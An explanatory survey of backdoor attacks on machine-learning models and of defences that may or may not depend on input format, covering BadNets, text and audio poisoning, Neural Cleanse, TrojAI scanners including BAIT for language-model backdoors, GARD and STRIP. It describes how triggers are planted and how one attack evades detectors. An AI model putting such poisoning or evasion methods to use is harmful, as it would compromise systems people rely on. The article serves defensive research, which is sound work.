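# Backdoor defences that do not depend on the input format

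## Backdoors, and where a defence depends on the input format

A backdoor, or Trojan, is behaviour hidden in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger might be a sticker on a road sign, a phrase in a film review, or a click in a voice recording. On all other inputs the model works normally, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything. Researchers first planted backdoors in deep neural networks in 2017, and hundreds of papers now describe ways to find or remove them. Most of these defences were built for images, and many rely on properties of images that few other kinds of data share. A smaller line of work looks for defences that would run on any input format, or modality, which is the kind of data a model takes, such as images, audio, text or network-flow records.

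### Planting a backdoor and measuring it

The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used 8,612 photographs of US road signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied some of the training photographs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, and labelled the altered stop signs "speed limit". A network trained on the originals and the copies classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

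This kind of attack needs no change to the training code. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the training of a backdoored model as one ordinary minimisation over clean examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and poisoned examples $(\tilde{x}_j, \tilde{y}_j)$:

$$\theta_\alpha = \arg\min_\theta \left( \sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_j L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j), \tilde{y}_j) \right)$$

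Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L$ is the loss (a penalty for wrong answers), and $\alpha$, the poisoning ratio, is the share of the training set that the attacker has poisoned. The sum over $i$ shrinks as the network gets ordinary signs right. The sum over $j$ shrinks as it learns to answer "speed limit" for stickered stop signs. The network can reduce both sums because it can use the sticker to tell the two cases apart. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the network's last convolutional layer that were active only when a trigger was in the image.

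Similar attacks work on speech recognisers. Koffas and Conti (2021), in *Can You Hear It?*, hid an ultrasonic signal in less than 1% of a recogniser's training data, and their attack succeeded 100% of the time. They could also manipulate an Android application by playing the inaudible sound over the air. Xin, Lyu and Ma (2026), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, used everyday sounds as triggers and had to poison 5% of the data to get nearly the same success rate. Because these sounds occur naturally, they can also set off the backdoor with no attacker present.

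For text, *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) describes a sentiment classifier that treats the phrase "James Bond: No Time to Die" as highly positive. With fifty poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 100% of the time and lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 points. With fifty examples that never contained the phrase, it still succeeded 49% of the time, so a search of the training data for odd phrases would have missed the backdoor.

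In these cases the attacker could act through the training data alone, for instance by leaving poisoned samples on the internet for someone to collect. Guo and colleagues call this partial control. Under full control the attacker trains the model, and can also alter the loss or the training settings, or edit the weights directly. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) gives an example for text, in which the attacker releases a language model whose weights already associate certain keywords with a chosen class. The association survives when the victim fine-tunes the model (trains it further) for sentiment classification.

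Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. In the notation of Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, with $T(x;\tau)$ for the operation that puts trigger $\tau$ on input $x$, and $t$ for the attacker's target class:

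$$\text{ACC} = \Pr[f_\theta(x) = y], \qquad \text{ASR} = \Pr[f_\theta(T(x;\tau)) = t]$$

Guo and colleagues exclude inputs that already belong to the target class $t$ from the attack success rate (ASR), because a model can classify a stickered speed-limit sign as a speed limit without having a backdoor.

ASR can be above zero even when a model has no backdoor. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, which calls ASR the "label flip rate", a model with no backdoor flips on 4.2% of the sentences that contain the trigger words, so a defence that gets ASR down to 4% there has no backdoor effect left to remove. ACC is an average, so it can hide larger losses on individual classes. The yellow square lowered the BadNets classifier's accuracy by 0.7 points overall but by 5.4 points on speed-limit signs, and a picture of a bomb as the trigger lowered it by 12 points on those signs. The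 two numbers are only meaningful together, since a defence can always lower ASR by wrecking the model. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that roughly 65% of those from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences report ASR, while only 48% and 39% report clean accuracy.

### What the defender has to work with

Suppose a carmaker buys the traffic-sign classifier from a contractor. It has the finished model and perhaps a few hundred trusted photographs of its own, called clean samples. Abad and colleagues call access to such a set a standard assumption in the literature. The carmaker does not have the contractor's training data, and it does not know whether there is a trigger or what it would look like.

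A carmaker could try to detect a backdoor in a model before putting the model in a car. The defence is white-box if the carmaker can inspect the model's weights, and black-box if it can only submit inputs and collect outputs. Some detectors use trigger inversion, which searches by optimisation for an input pattern that behaves like the attacker's trigger. Neural Cleanse is the best-known early example. Others use weight analysis, which judges the model from its parameters without running it on any input. This approach developed largely around TrojAI, a US government research programme on finding backdoored models.

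Detecting a bad input is a separate task, done while the car is driving. The detector has to flag or pass each photograph before the car acts on it. It can often work from the model's outputs alone, though it usually needs the full set of class probabilities, not only the winning label. Speed matters much more than in a one-off inspection, and so do false alarms, because nearly every sign the camera photographs will be clean.

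The carmaker could also repair the model without first checking it for a backdoor. Post-training removal, or purification, changes a trained model's weights so that its backdoor stops working. The defender needs access to the weights, and usually clean samples as well, to keep ACC from falling while ASR comes down. Guo and colleagues point out that a defender can do this pre-emptively to any suspect model, provided the change is small enough not to affect normal performance.

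A company that trains its own model can also look for poisoned examples in the training set, which buyers of finished models cannot do. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed work after training, and 33% work during it.

What the defender can see has some bearing on whether a defence depends on the input format. The weights of a sign classifier and a speech recogniser are both arrays of real numbers, so they have much more in common than a photograph and a sentence do.

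### Where the format gets in

A defence can depend on the input format in at least six places, which the sign classifier, the speech recogniser and the sentiment classifier help illustrate.

A defence can depend on the input format through the way it perturbs inputs. *STEP* (2026), a paper on detecting audio backdoors, describes two well-known detectors that use perturbation. STRIP superimposes other content on the input and measures the entropy of the predictions, or how much they scatter. The predictions vary when other pictures are laid over a clean stop sign, but stay at "speed limit" when the sign has a trigger sticker, because the sticker dominates. SCALE-UP scales the input and checks whether the prediction holds. Both operations also make sense for recordings, which can be mixed and amplified much as pictures can. They don't make direct sense for sentences, because a text model receives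 each word as an index into a vocabulary, and doubling the index of "film" gives an unrelated word.

The same trouble affects the mathematical description of the trigger. Guo and colleagues describe the BadNets trigger by a pattern $v$ and a mask $m$ of zeros and ones over pixel positions $i,j$. A pixel comes from the pattern where the mask is one and from the original picture $x$ where it is zero, which amounts to:

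$$\tilde{x}_{ij} = m_{ij}\,v_{ij} + (1 - m_{ij})\,x_{ij}$$

A later variant replaces $v_{ij}$ with the blend $\lambda v_{ij} + (1-\lambda)x_{ij}$, so that a pair of glasses can appear faintly over a face. Audio fits this scheme with one time axis in place of two spatial ones. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) in effect adjust the blend when they vary the loudness of speech relative to the clicking sounds they use as triggers. Text does not fit, because no word lies 20% of the way from "dull" to "Bond", so an optimiser cannot search for $v$ in small steps. The notation $T(x;\tau)$ covers every format in principle, since $T$ can be any operation, but someone has to specify $T$ before a defence can search for $\tau$. Even switching from colour to greyscale images can require changes to a defence. Abad and colleagues could not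 run the detector Unicorn on greyscale images without modifying it, so they left it out of their tests on handwritten digits.

Data augmentation is easier to overlook because image pipelines use it so routinely that papers may mention it only in passing. It means making altered copies of an input that should keep the original's meaning. Some defences depend on it entirely. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) describes one that shrinks and flips each picture, because a fixed trigger is much less effective once its position or appearance changes. A mirrored photograph of a road still shows a road, but reversing the words of a film review or playing a speech recording backwards makes it unintelligible.

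Some defences also need labelled data. To fine-tune the sign classifier on clean samples, the carmaker needs the right class for each photograph, which anyone can supply, but labelling network traffic may take a trained analyst. Some models have no classes at all, because self-supervised learning trains them without human labels. The image encoders SimCLR and CLIP, for example, turn a picture into a list of numbers for other people's classifiers to use. An attacker can backdoor such an encoder, and the classifiers built on it inherit the backdoor. A removal method whose loss function compares a predicted class with a true one cannot be applied to the encoder alone.

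The form of the output also matters, and it tends to change with the input. Neural Cleanse treats each class in turn as the possible target, so it runs three searches on the sign classifier. A model that writes captions has no list of classes to search. Wan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*, count Neural Cleanse among several defences that work only for classification, and note that BYE works only for models that generate text one token after another. Abbasi and colleagues make a similar point within computer vision, where the goal of an attack on an object detector may be to make a pedestrian vanish rather than to relabel anything. ACC also needs a replacement when there are no classes. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses SPICE, a score that compares the objects,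 attributes and relations in a generated caption with those in a reference.

Finally, a defence can depend on the model's architecture. Architecture is not strictly a property of the input, but designers choose it to suit the format, so a defence tuned to convolutional networks, the usual design for images, is in practice tuned to images. Abad and colleagues measured the effect of architecture with the format held constant. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs, the defence Trap and Replace reduced ASR to about 7% on a convolutional network but left it at about 51% on a vision transformer, a design adapted from text models.

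A defence is format-agnostic if its procedure runs unchanged when the input format changes. Nobody has to write a new perturbation, trigger description or augmentation, find labels that the original did not need, redefine the output, or adapt the method to another architecture. A defence is multi-domain if it keeps one principle across formats but needs at least one of these changes for each. STRIP is multi-domain. *STEP* reports that researchers have extended STRIP's principle to several modalities, but somebody had to decide what superimposing means for a sentence.

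The definition covers a method's procedure but not its settings, so a method can meet it and still need a new threshold or learning rate for each kind of data. Abad and colleagues ran their selected defences with default settings on three image collections of increasing difficulty, and for most defences the remaining ASR varied greatly between collections. If default settings do not carry over from digits to photographs, they probably won't carry over from photographs to speech.

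### Why anyone would want a format-agnostic defence

Training a large model is expensive, so people outsource it or download a finished model and adapt it, and the model they receive can contain a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of their backdoored US sign classifier on Swedish signs, the new model scored 74.9% on clean pictures and 61.6% on triggered ones. A Swedish model made from a US classifier without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The Swedish user had not added the backdoor and had never seen the trigger. Someone in that position can receive a vision model one month and a speech model the next, and a defence that relies on guessing the trigger's shape needs a new guess for each.

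Existing research is of limited use to someone who needs a defence that does not depend on the input format, because so much of it is about images. Wang and colleagues reviewed work from 2017 to 2021 and wrote in 2022 that an "overwhelming majority" of it concerned visual models. That was an impression of a young field, but Abad and colleagues have since counted. Images are the most common kind of data in the 183 papers they reviewed, though text has received more attention since 2022. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of small images, so at least that share used images. Of the defences they could classify, they classed 140 as working on one kind of data and 20, or one in eight, as working on several.

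The exact ratio may be misleading. The papers come from nine conferences in security, general AI and computer vision. None specialises in language or speech, where text and audio defences would likely appear, so the sample probably exaggerates the gap. The count also partly reflects what researchers chose to test, since a method that would work on audio counts as single-domain if nobody tried it on audio.

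Of the 20 defences that cover several kinds of data, 14 (70%) work on the model's parameters and only 4 (20%) on its inputs, though a defence can belong to more than one group. These are 14 of about 76 parameter-based defences and 4 of about 72 input-based ones. The difference fits what one would expect from the six places, since a method that never touches the input avoids the perturbation problem. However, it is only a correlation across papers, and it does not show that the parameter-based methods work equally well on each format.

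New formats keep appearing, and each tends to get its own defence. Wan and colleagues studied models that take an image and a text prompt and produce their answer by gradually filling in masked words. They found that a standard poisoning recipe, designed for an older type of model, easily planted backdoors in these models, and that existing defences did not transfer to them. They then built a defence that uses the models' ability to cope with masked input, and it cut ASR from over 90% to typically under 5%. This is a good result for that family of models, but the defence does not help a user with a speech recogniser.

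Abad and colleagues count defences that do not depend on the kind of data as one of the field's open challenges, but they warn that very general methods can lose effectiveness and that in industry a specialised defence is often more reliable. They recommend combining the two. The warning is plausible, but it is their judgement, which they did not test. Their experiments used only images, and they leave the comparison of domain-agnostic defences to future work.

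## Trigger inversion: a defence that must be rebuilt for each format

Trigger inversion is the easiest place to examine Abad and colleagues' preference for specialised defences, because researchers have rebuilt it for several formats and measured the result each time. They first developed the technique on images, and most of its steps rely on images.

### Neural Cleanse

To make a clean sign classifier call every picture a speed limit, someone would have to alter a large part of each picture. In a backdoored classifier a small sticker is enough. In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, turned this difference into a detector. For each class $t$ they estimate $\delta_{\forall\to t}$, the smallest single change that sends inputs of every other class to $t$. If $T_t$ is the attacker's trigger for class $t$, then:

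$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_{\forall\to i}$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the trigger is one such change. The right-hand one is an assumption about attackers, who have a reason to keep triggers small so that nobody notices them.

To estimate that change, the method stamps candidate triggers onto clean pictures $x$. It uses the same formula as for the BadNets trigger, with $m$ for the mask and $p$ for the pattern:

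$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,p$$

Here, though, the mask can take any value between 0 and 1 at each pixel position, so that an optimiser can change it in small steps. With $f$ for the model and $\ell$ for the classification loss, the search solves:

$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \sum_{x} \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The first term falls as the model assigns more of the stamped pictures to class $t$. The second is the sum of the mask's entries, so it penalises candidates that cover a larger area. During the search, the method adjusts $\lambda$ so that the candidate still moves more than 99% of the clean pictures to $t$. Every class therefore gets a working candidate trigger, even in a clean model, so only the candidate's size can help reveal a backdoor.

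After running the search once per class, Neural Cleanse looks for a class whose mask is abnormally small. It computes the median mask size, each mask's distance from that median, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD). A class's anomaly index is its mask's distance divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. The method flags a class when its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

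Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers of digits, road signs and faces. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2. In a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, the method also flagged 23 classes without a backdoor. The recovered triggers were often close to the real ones when the attacker had only poisoned the training data. For a 16-pixel square on the digits, the method recovered a mask of size 12. In two face recognisers where the attackers had designed the trigger around particular neurons, the recovered trigger was several times smaller than the original and in a different place, but it was still good enough to repair the model. To repair each model, the researchers stamped the recovered trigger onto some clean pictures, kept the correct labels, and trained the model on the mixture for one epoch (one pass through the data). ASR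 fell below 7% in all six, and ACC dropped by at most 3.6 points.

The detector has limits even on images. In 32-by-32-pixel images of road signs, triggers larger than 14 by 14 pixels no longer stood out. Detection also became very difficult when the attacker planted separate backdoors for more than 8 of the 43 sign classes, because small masks were no longer unusual. Searching all 1,283 classes of the face recogniser took 5.2 hours, although a version that drops unpromising classes early took 1.3 hours.

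Very little of this procedure would work on a sentence. Words cannot be blended, which rules out the stamping formula and a direct search in small steps. Sentences also vary in length, so a given mask position may not exist, and an attacker normally inserts a trigger word between other words instead of covering one. The penalty $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is suitable only if covered area is a fair measure of how conspicuous a trigger is. Only the outlier test does not depend on the format, since it takes a list of sizes, but it needs a reasonable number of classes. With two classes, as in a sentiment classifier, it can never flag anything, because both masks are equally far from the median and so have an index of 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, whatever their sizes.

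Wang, Yao and colleagues acknowledged that they tested Neural Cleanse only on vision models. They expected its underlying idea, that a backdoored class is easier to reach than the others, to hold in any domain. But they wrote that using it outside vision would require reformulating the stamping operation and the measure of vulnerability. By the definitions used here, Neural Cleanse is at best the start of a multi-domain defence.

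### Searching over words

A text model looks up each token (a word or piece of a word) in a table and replaces it with a vector, called its embedding. The defender can compute a gradient with respect to that vector, which shows how to move it to make the target class more likely. But a small step from the embedding of "dull" lands on a vector that belongs to no token, and the nearest token is usually still "dull". A large step may land near another word, but the gradient is reliable only near the starting point, so the new word may not help. The defender can try every word one at a time, but not every phrase of several words, because the number of combinations multiplies with each added word.

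The usual way round this is to search over mixtures of words. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and give the model

$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{V} w_i\, e_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{V} w_i = 1$$

in place of a real token. The weights $w_i$ can change gradually, so an optimiser can adjust them by gradient descent just as it adjusts a mask. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the mixture is an actual token. The trouble is that the optimiser may settle on a little of everything, a mixture that flips the model's answer and that nobody could type.

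The mask has no obvious replacement in text. One could count the inserted words, but that count takes only a few values, and a short, strongly worded phrase may also flip many reviews in a clean sentiment classifier. Text methods therefore need another way to decide whether a phrase they have found is a backdoor trigger.

### One team's versions for four kinds of model

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, describes how one team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts dealt with these problems over several years. Each round of the programme used a set of clean and backdoored models of a particular kind. The programme scored detectors mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores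 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

The team's image work kept the mask and pattern and made the search faster and more reliable. K-Arm optimises the trigger for one class for a few steps, then chooses the next class according to how small its candidate trigger is and how fast that trigger is shrinking. The choice is partly random, so a class whose trigger shrinks slowly at first can still be chosen later. This matters because in one TrojAI model the true target's trigger stayed larger than many others until the fifth round of optimisation. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another early scanner, ABS.

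Ex-Ray deals with false alarms caused by natural features, which can change the class a model assigns to a picture even when nobody has attacked the model. It finds the neurons that distinguish two classes in clean pictures and compares them with the neurons that the candidate trigger affects. If the two sets largely overlap, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural. Adding this check raised Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

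Unicorn comes closest to a general account of triggers. It assumes that every trigger replaces elements of the input in some space, not necessarily pixel space, and it learns a transformation into that space along with the mask and pattern. This lets it recover triggers such as image filters, which change every pixel. On two image collections, its recovered triggers reached an average ASR of 95.6%. But it generalises only across kinds of image trigger, and it needed modifying even for greyscale digits.

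For text, the team built a new method, PICCOLO, which represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Text models normally split words into tokens by a fixed procedure that has no gradient, so PICCOLO replaces this step with matrix multiplications that give the same result for real words. It then inserts the unknown word into sample sentences and optimises its probabilities until the sentences change class. Next, it takes the most probable words and checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to any one of them, rather than trying to recover the exact trigger, whose length the defender does not know. PICCOLO uses this check to decide whether a model is backdoored, where Neural Cleanse uses mask size. On 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, and on two newer attacks, PICCOLO reached an AUC of around 0.9.

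DBS, the team's next text method, tackles the unusable mixtures. It computes the weights from adjustable scores $z_i$ with a softmax function:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

When the temperature $\tau$ is low, almost all the weight goes to the token with the highest score, so the result is a real token. But the loss changes so abruptly that the optimiser gets stuck on tokens that do not activate the backdoor. At a higher temperature the optimiser moves more freely but returns mixtures of tokens. DBS changes the temperature as it searches, gradually narrowing the search towards single tokens. It outperformed four other methods on 1,584 TrojAI models and 120 models with stealthier backdoors. Repairing models with the triggers it recovered reduced ASR from 98.7% to 5.8%.

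Object detectors take images as input, but the image methods still failed on them, this time because of the output. A detector draws many boxes on a picture and gives each a class, so a defender has to consider which object the attacker wants to disguise, which class it should be mistaken for, and in which box. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took 50 hours on average to check one model, while the programme allowed ten minutes. The team's scanner, ODSCAN, first picks the most likely pairs of victim and target classes. It tries to change all the boxes at once for a few steps, then concentrates on those whose confidence in the target class rises most.

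ODSCAN also restricts the mask to polygons. The team reasoned that triggers for object detectors are mostly patches, since an attacker can stick a patch on a car more easily than recolour a whole street. Its final test uses ASR and the confidence of the boxes instead of trigger size, because ordinary adversarial patches can fool more than half of the inputs even on a clean detector. On 594 models, its average accuracy was 0.94, against 0.61 for six scanners the team had adapted from image classification.

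For large language models, the team switched to BAIT, which searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. Suppose a backdoor makes a model answer "Click this link for more information" whenever a secret phrase appears. Training the backdoor teaches the model to strongly associate each word of that answer with the words before it. If the defender gives the model ordinary prompts without the trigger and starts its answer with "Click", the rest of the sentence becomes likely regardless of the prompt. In a clean model, the continuation should depend much more on the prompt. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the answer, averages the next-token probabilities over many prompts, and follows the most promising tokens. It flags the model if some sequence stays highly probable throughout.

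This avoids the problem of optimising over discrete trigger words, and it works the same way whether the trigger is one phrase or a pair split between the system prompt and the user's message. The team tested both kinds on 125 models, including three closed models it had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, against 0.61 for five adapted token-search methods, including DBS. It scored 1.00 in the programme's own language-model round, and again on a revised version without any tuning.

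BAIT depends on the backdoor having a fixed target text. The backdoored models in these tests produced set sentences, mostly of 5 to 20 words. If a backdoor instead made a model write subtly unsafe code that was different each time, BAIT would have no such sentence to find. BAIT also relies on the model predicting each token from the ones before it, so it would not carry over directly to an image classifier or to the diffusion language models that Wan and colleagues studied, which fill in masked words.

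Over the rounds that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion, the Purdue team's AUC was 0.90–0.92 on image classification, 0.92–0.94 on text tasks, 0.96 and 0.93 on object detection, and 1.00 on language models. The list covers only the rounds where trigger inversion gave acceptable results, a little more than half of the total, so it is not a fair sample. Results also varied between teams. Indiana University Bloomington's inversion methods scored only 0.61–0.71 on image classification, but 0.95 on one sentiment round where Purdue's scored 0.94. Trigger inversion can therefore work well on very different models when a capable team redesigns it for each, and the programme found overall that moving a technique between domains took significant work.

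The redesigns also share a weakness. Gradient-based searches do well on ordinary backdoors partly because of how the model's output behaves around inputs that contain the trigger. GRASP, an attack from the same programme, trains a backdoor so that the output changes less sharply around those inputs, and it evaded the searches without making the backdoor less effective.

### Models that take images and text together

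A dual-key backdoor in a model that answers questions about pictures activates only when the image contains a certain patch and the question contains a certain word. An image-only search finds nothing, because no patch changes the answer while the question is clean, so the defender has to search for the patch and the word together.

Reese and colleagues describe TIJO, a 2023 method from the research institute SRI that optimises the two parts together. In these models, a separate object detector typically runs first and passes a description of each detected box to the part that combines image and text. TIJO therefore searches over the numerical features that describe the boxes rather than over pixels. It adds its candidate to every box because the defender does not know where the patch would go. It also swaps tokens in the question, and repeats the search for every possible answer. On TrojVQA,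 a set of such models, this raised the AUC for dual-key backdoors from 0.6 to 0.92.

Moving from pixels to features removes one dependence on the image format. The features of an audio clip are also a list of numbers, so the same search might also work there. However, TIJO still needs a separate procedure for words and a list of answers to go through, and its image half relies on detected boxes.

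CLIP has no fixed list of classes. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. A user can classify a picture by comparing its embedding with those of any phrases they choose, such as "a photo of a mushroom". *InverTune*, which Sun, Li and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, describes a way to find the target without searching for a trigger for every phrase.

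InverTune first computes a universal adversarial perturbation, which is one fixed change that makes the model misclassify most pictures. On a clean model the resulting mistakes are spread fairly evenly over the classes. On a backdoored one they tend to fall on the attacker's target, probably because the backdoor has left an easy route there. InverTune takes the class whose share of the predictions rises most:

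$$y_t = \arg\max_{y} \big(P_{\text{adv}}(y) - P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)$$

Here $P_{\text{clean}}$ and $P_{\text{adv}}$ are the shares of pictures that the model assigns to class $y$ before and after the change. The formula still requires a set of candidate classes, but the compute-intensive trigger search now runs only once.

That search uses the same mask and pattern as Neural Cleanse, but its loss has more terms, four in all. The first moves the embedding of the stamped picture towards the target phrase and away from the others. The second keeps that embedding close to the original, the third keeps the picture looking similar according to a standard measure of image structure, and the fourth penalises the size of the mask. InverTune then compares the network's activity on clean and stamped pictures, finds the layers where it differs most, and retrains only the neurons in those layers that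 react most.

On a CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder, Sun and colleagues used InverTune to reduce the ASR of BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP models, from 98.36% to 0.49%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell from 58.32% to 55.25%. Across all six attacks they tried, ASR on ImageNet ended at about 1% or less, and accuracy fell by at most 5.2 points. InverTune used 50,000 clean images, a tenth of what competing methods used. Although the model is multimodal, all the triggers were in the image, and the search changes only the image.

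### The case for specialising

Each of the redesigns above was worth the effort, judging by the comparisons with methods that developers had adapted rather than redesigned. A specialised defence can use facts about a format that a general one must ignore. GARD, a method for repairing CLIP, is a strong recent example because its developers measured how much one such fact contributes.

Image triggers can be patches or faint changes spread over the whole picture. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, took two backdoored CLIP encoders, one with each kind of trigger, and searched for changes to 256 clean images that would move their embeddings as far as possible. The search used no information about the trigger or the target. On the encoder with a spread-out trigger (from an attack called BadVision), a faint change over the whole image raised the probability of the attacker's target class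 by 30.61 percentage points, and a patch raised it by 0.03. On the encoder with a patch trigger (BadCLIP), a patch raised it by 3.43 points and a faint change by 0.11. The patch had this effect even though the real trigger was a quarter of its area and in a different part of the picture.

GARD uses both kinds of change. For the faint one it looks for

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \big[\,1 - \text{sim}\big(f(x+\delta), f(x)\big)\big]$$

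where $f$ is the image encoder, sim is cosine similarity (a measure of whether two embeddings point the same way), and $\epsilon$ limits the change to 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. A similar search fills a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the middle of the image. GARD then trains the encoder to give both altered pictures the same embedding as the clean original, while continuing CLIP's normal training on matched pictures and captions. It alternates between searching and training, and never estimates a target class or reconstructs a trigger.

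Wang, Cai and colleagues tested GARD against six attacks on two image encoders, a vision transformer and a convolutional network. It reduced ASR to below 1% in all 12 combinations, which none of the four other defences they ran did. Accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points on the transformer and 6.2 points on the convolutional network. They also tested attackers who knew how GARD worked and trained their backdoors to survive it, and ASR still ended below 1%.

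The best evidence for specialising comes from tests that removed parts of the method. Without the patch search, ASR on BadCLIP stayed at 99.84%. Without the search over the whole image, ASR on BadVision was 36.63%. Without either search, only ordinary training on clean pictures and captions remained, and ASR was 99.90% on BadCLIP and 73.87% on BadVision. So in this design, nearly all of the protection comes from knowing the forms that image triggers take.

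The same knowledge can do harm when it is too narrow. InverTune uses a patch to identify the target class. When Wang, Cai and colleagues replaced BadCLIP's patch with a spread-out trigger aimed at "banana", InverTune misidentified the target as "screen" and left ASR at 72.62%. When given the correct target, it reduced ASR to 3.45%. GARD might similarly fail on triggers that are neither patches nor faint additions. Its tests, unlike InverTune's, did not include WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the picture.

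The comparison with InverTune needs some caution because it comes from the developers of a rival defence. On the convolutional encoder, they measured an ASR of 6.06% for BadCLIP after applying InverTune, whereas Sun and colleagues had reported 0.49%. The two groups trained their backdoored models separately, which may explain the difference.

GARD also needs a large, clean set of images. With 20,000 clean images it reduced BadVision's ASR to 0.63%, but with 5,000 it left 61.10%, and with 1,000 it left 87.59%. Adding a single poisoned image to the 20,000 raised BadCLIP's ASR after treatment from 0.82% to 19.03%, and adding two raised it to 68.68%. A defender with a few hundred trusted photographs, like the carmaker in the earlier example, could not expect the results GARD achieved with 20,000 clean images.

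The 12 combinations are weak evidence about other formats, because they cover six attacks on two encoders and every trigger is visual. The text encoder takes part in the training, but none of the attacks went through it. The experiments also did not compare GARD with a strong format-agnostic method. The closest baseline was plain fine-tuning. The baselines did not include TSC, a removal method based on symmetries in a network's weights, which its developers have also tried on CLIP. GARD's results therefore support using knowledge of images to defend an image encoder, but they do not show how much less protection a general method would provide.

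Some of GARD might transfer to other formats. In audio, a short click seems a reasonable counterpart to a patch, and faint noise throughout a recording to a spread-out change, though Wang, Cai and colleagues did not try either. Text is harder, because a word has no faint version and a change to an embedding may not match anything an attacker could write. The step that pulls altered inputs back to the clean embedding operates on vectors alone, so it could run on any encoder once someone had worked out how to alter the inputs.

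## STRIP-ViTA: detecting triggers by perturbing images, text and audio

A defender who screens inputs at run time does not have to work out what the trigger looks like, because an attacker must submit the trigger to use the backdoor. STRIP takes advantage of this on images by superimposing other content on an input and measuring how much the model's predictions vary. Its successor, STRIP-ViTA, extends the method to text and audio.

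### How the detector works

Most attackers want a trigger that works on any input. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *STRIP* that this also makes the trigger detectable. In their example, a backdoored classifier of handwritten digits reads any digit as a 7 when there is a small square in the bottom-right corner. They took a picture of an 8 and blended it in turn with pictures of a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. The classifier's answer changed from blend to blend when the square was absent, but was always 7 when it was present.

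STRIP makes $N$ copies of each incoming input, disturbs every copy differently, runs them all through the model and computes the average entropy of the predictions:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here $M$ is the number of classes and $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $i$ for copy $n$. $H$ is 0 bits if the model puts all the probability on one class for every copy, and $\log_2 M$ bits if it spreads the probability evenly for every copy (3.32 bits for ten classes). STRIP flags the input if $H$ is at or below a threshold.

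Suppose a ten-class model gives one class a probability of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other nine. The entropy of that prediction is:

$$-0.99\log_2 0.99 \;-\; 0.01\log_2\frac{0.01}{9} \;\approx\; 0.014 + 0.098 \;\approx\; 0.11$$

If the predictions for all the copies look like this, $H$ is also 0.11. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019), which introduced STRIP-ViTA, used a threshold of 0.2524 for one classifier of CIFAR10 photographs, so the detector would flag this input. If the model instead split its probability 60–40 between two classes on every copy, $H$ would be 0.97 and the input would pass. Gao, Xu and colleagues measured the same average for clean pictures on one of their CIFAR10 models.

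The formula does not quite match the idea behind it, because it averages the uncertainty within each prediction and ignores disagreement between predictions. If a model confidently read the blends of a clean 8 as a 5, a 3 and a 0, $H$ would be close to zero and STRIP would wrongly flag the picture. The method works because models are usually unsure about a blend of two pictures, but they may not be unsure about inputs disturbed in other ways.

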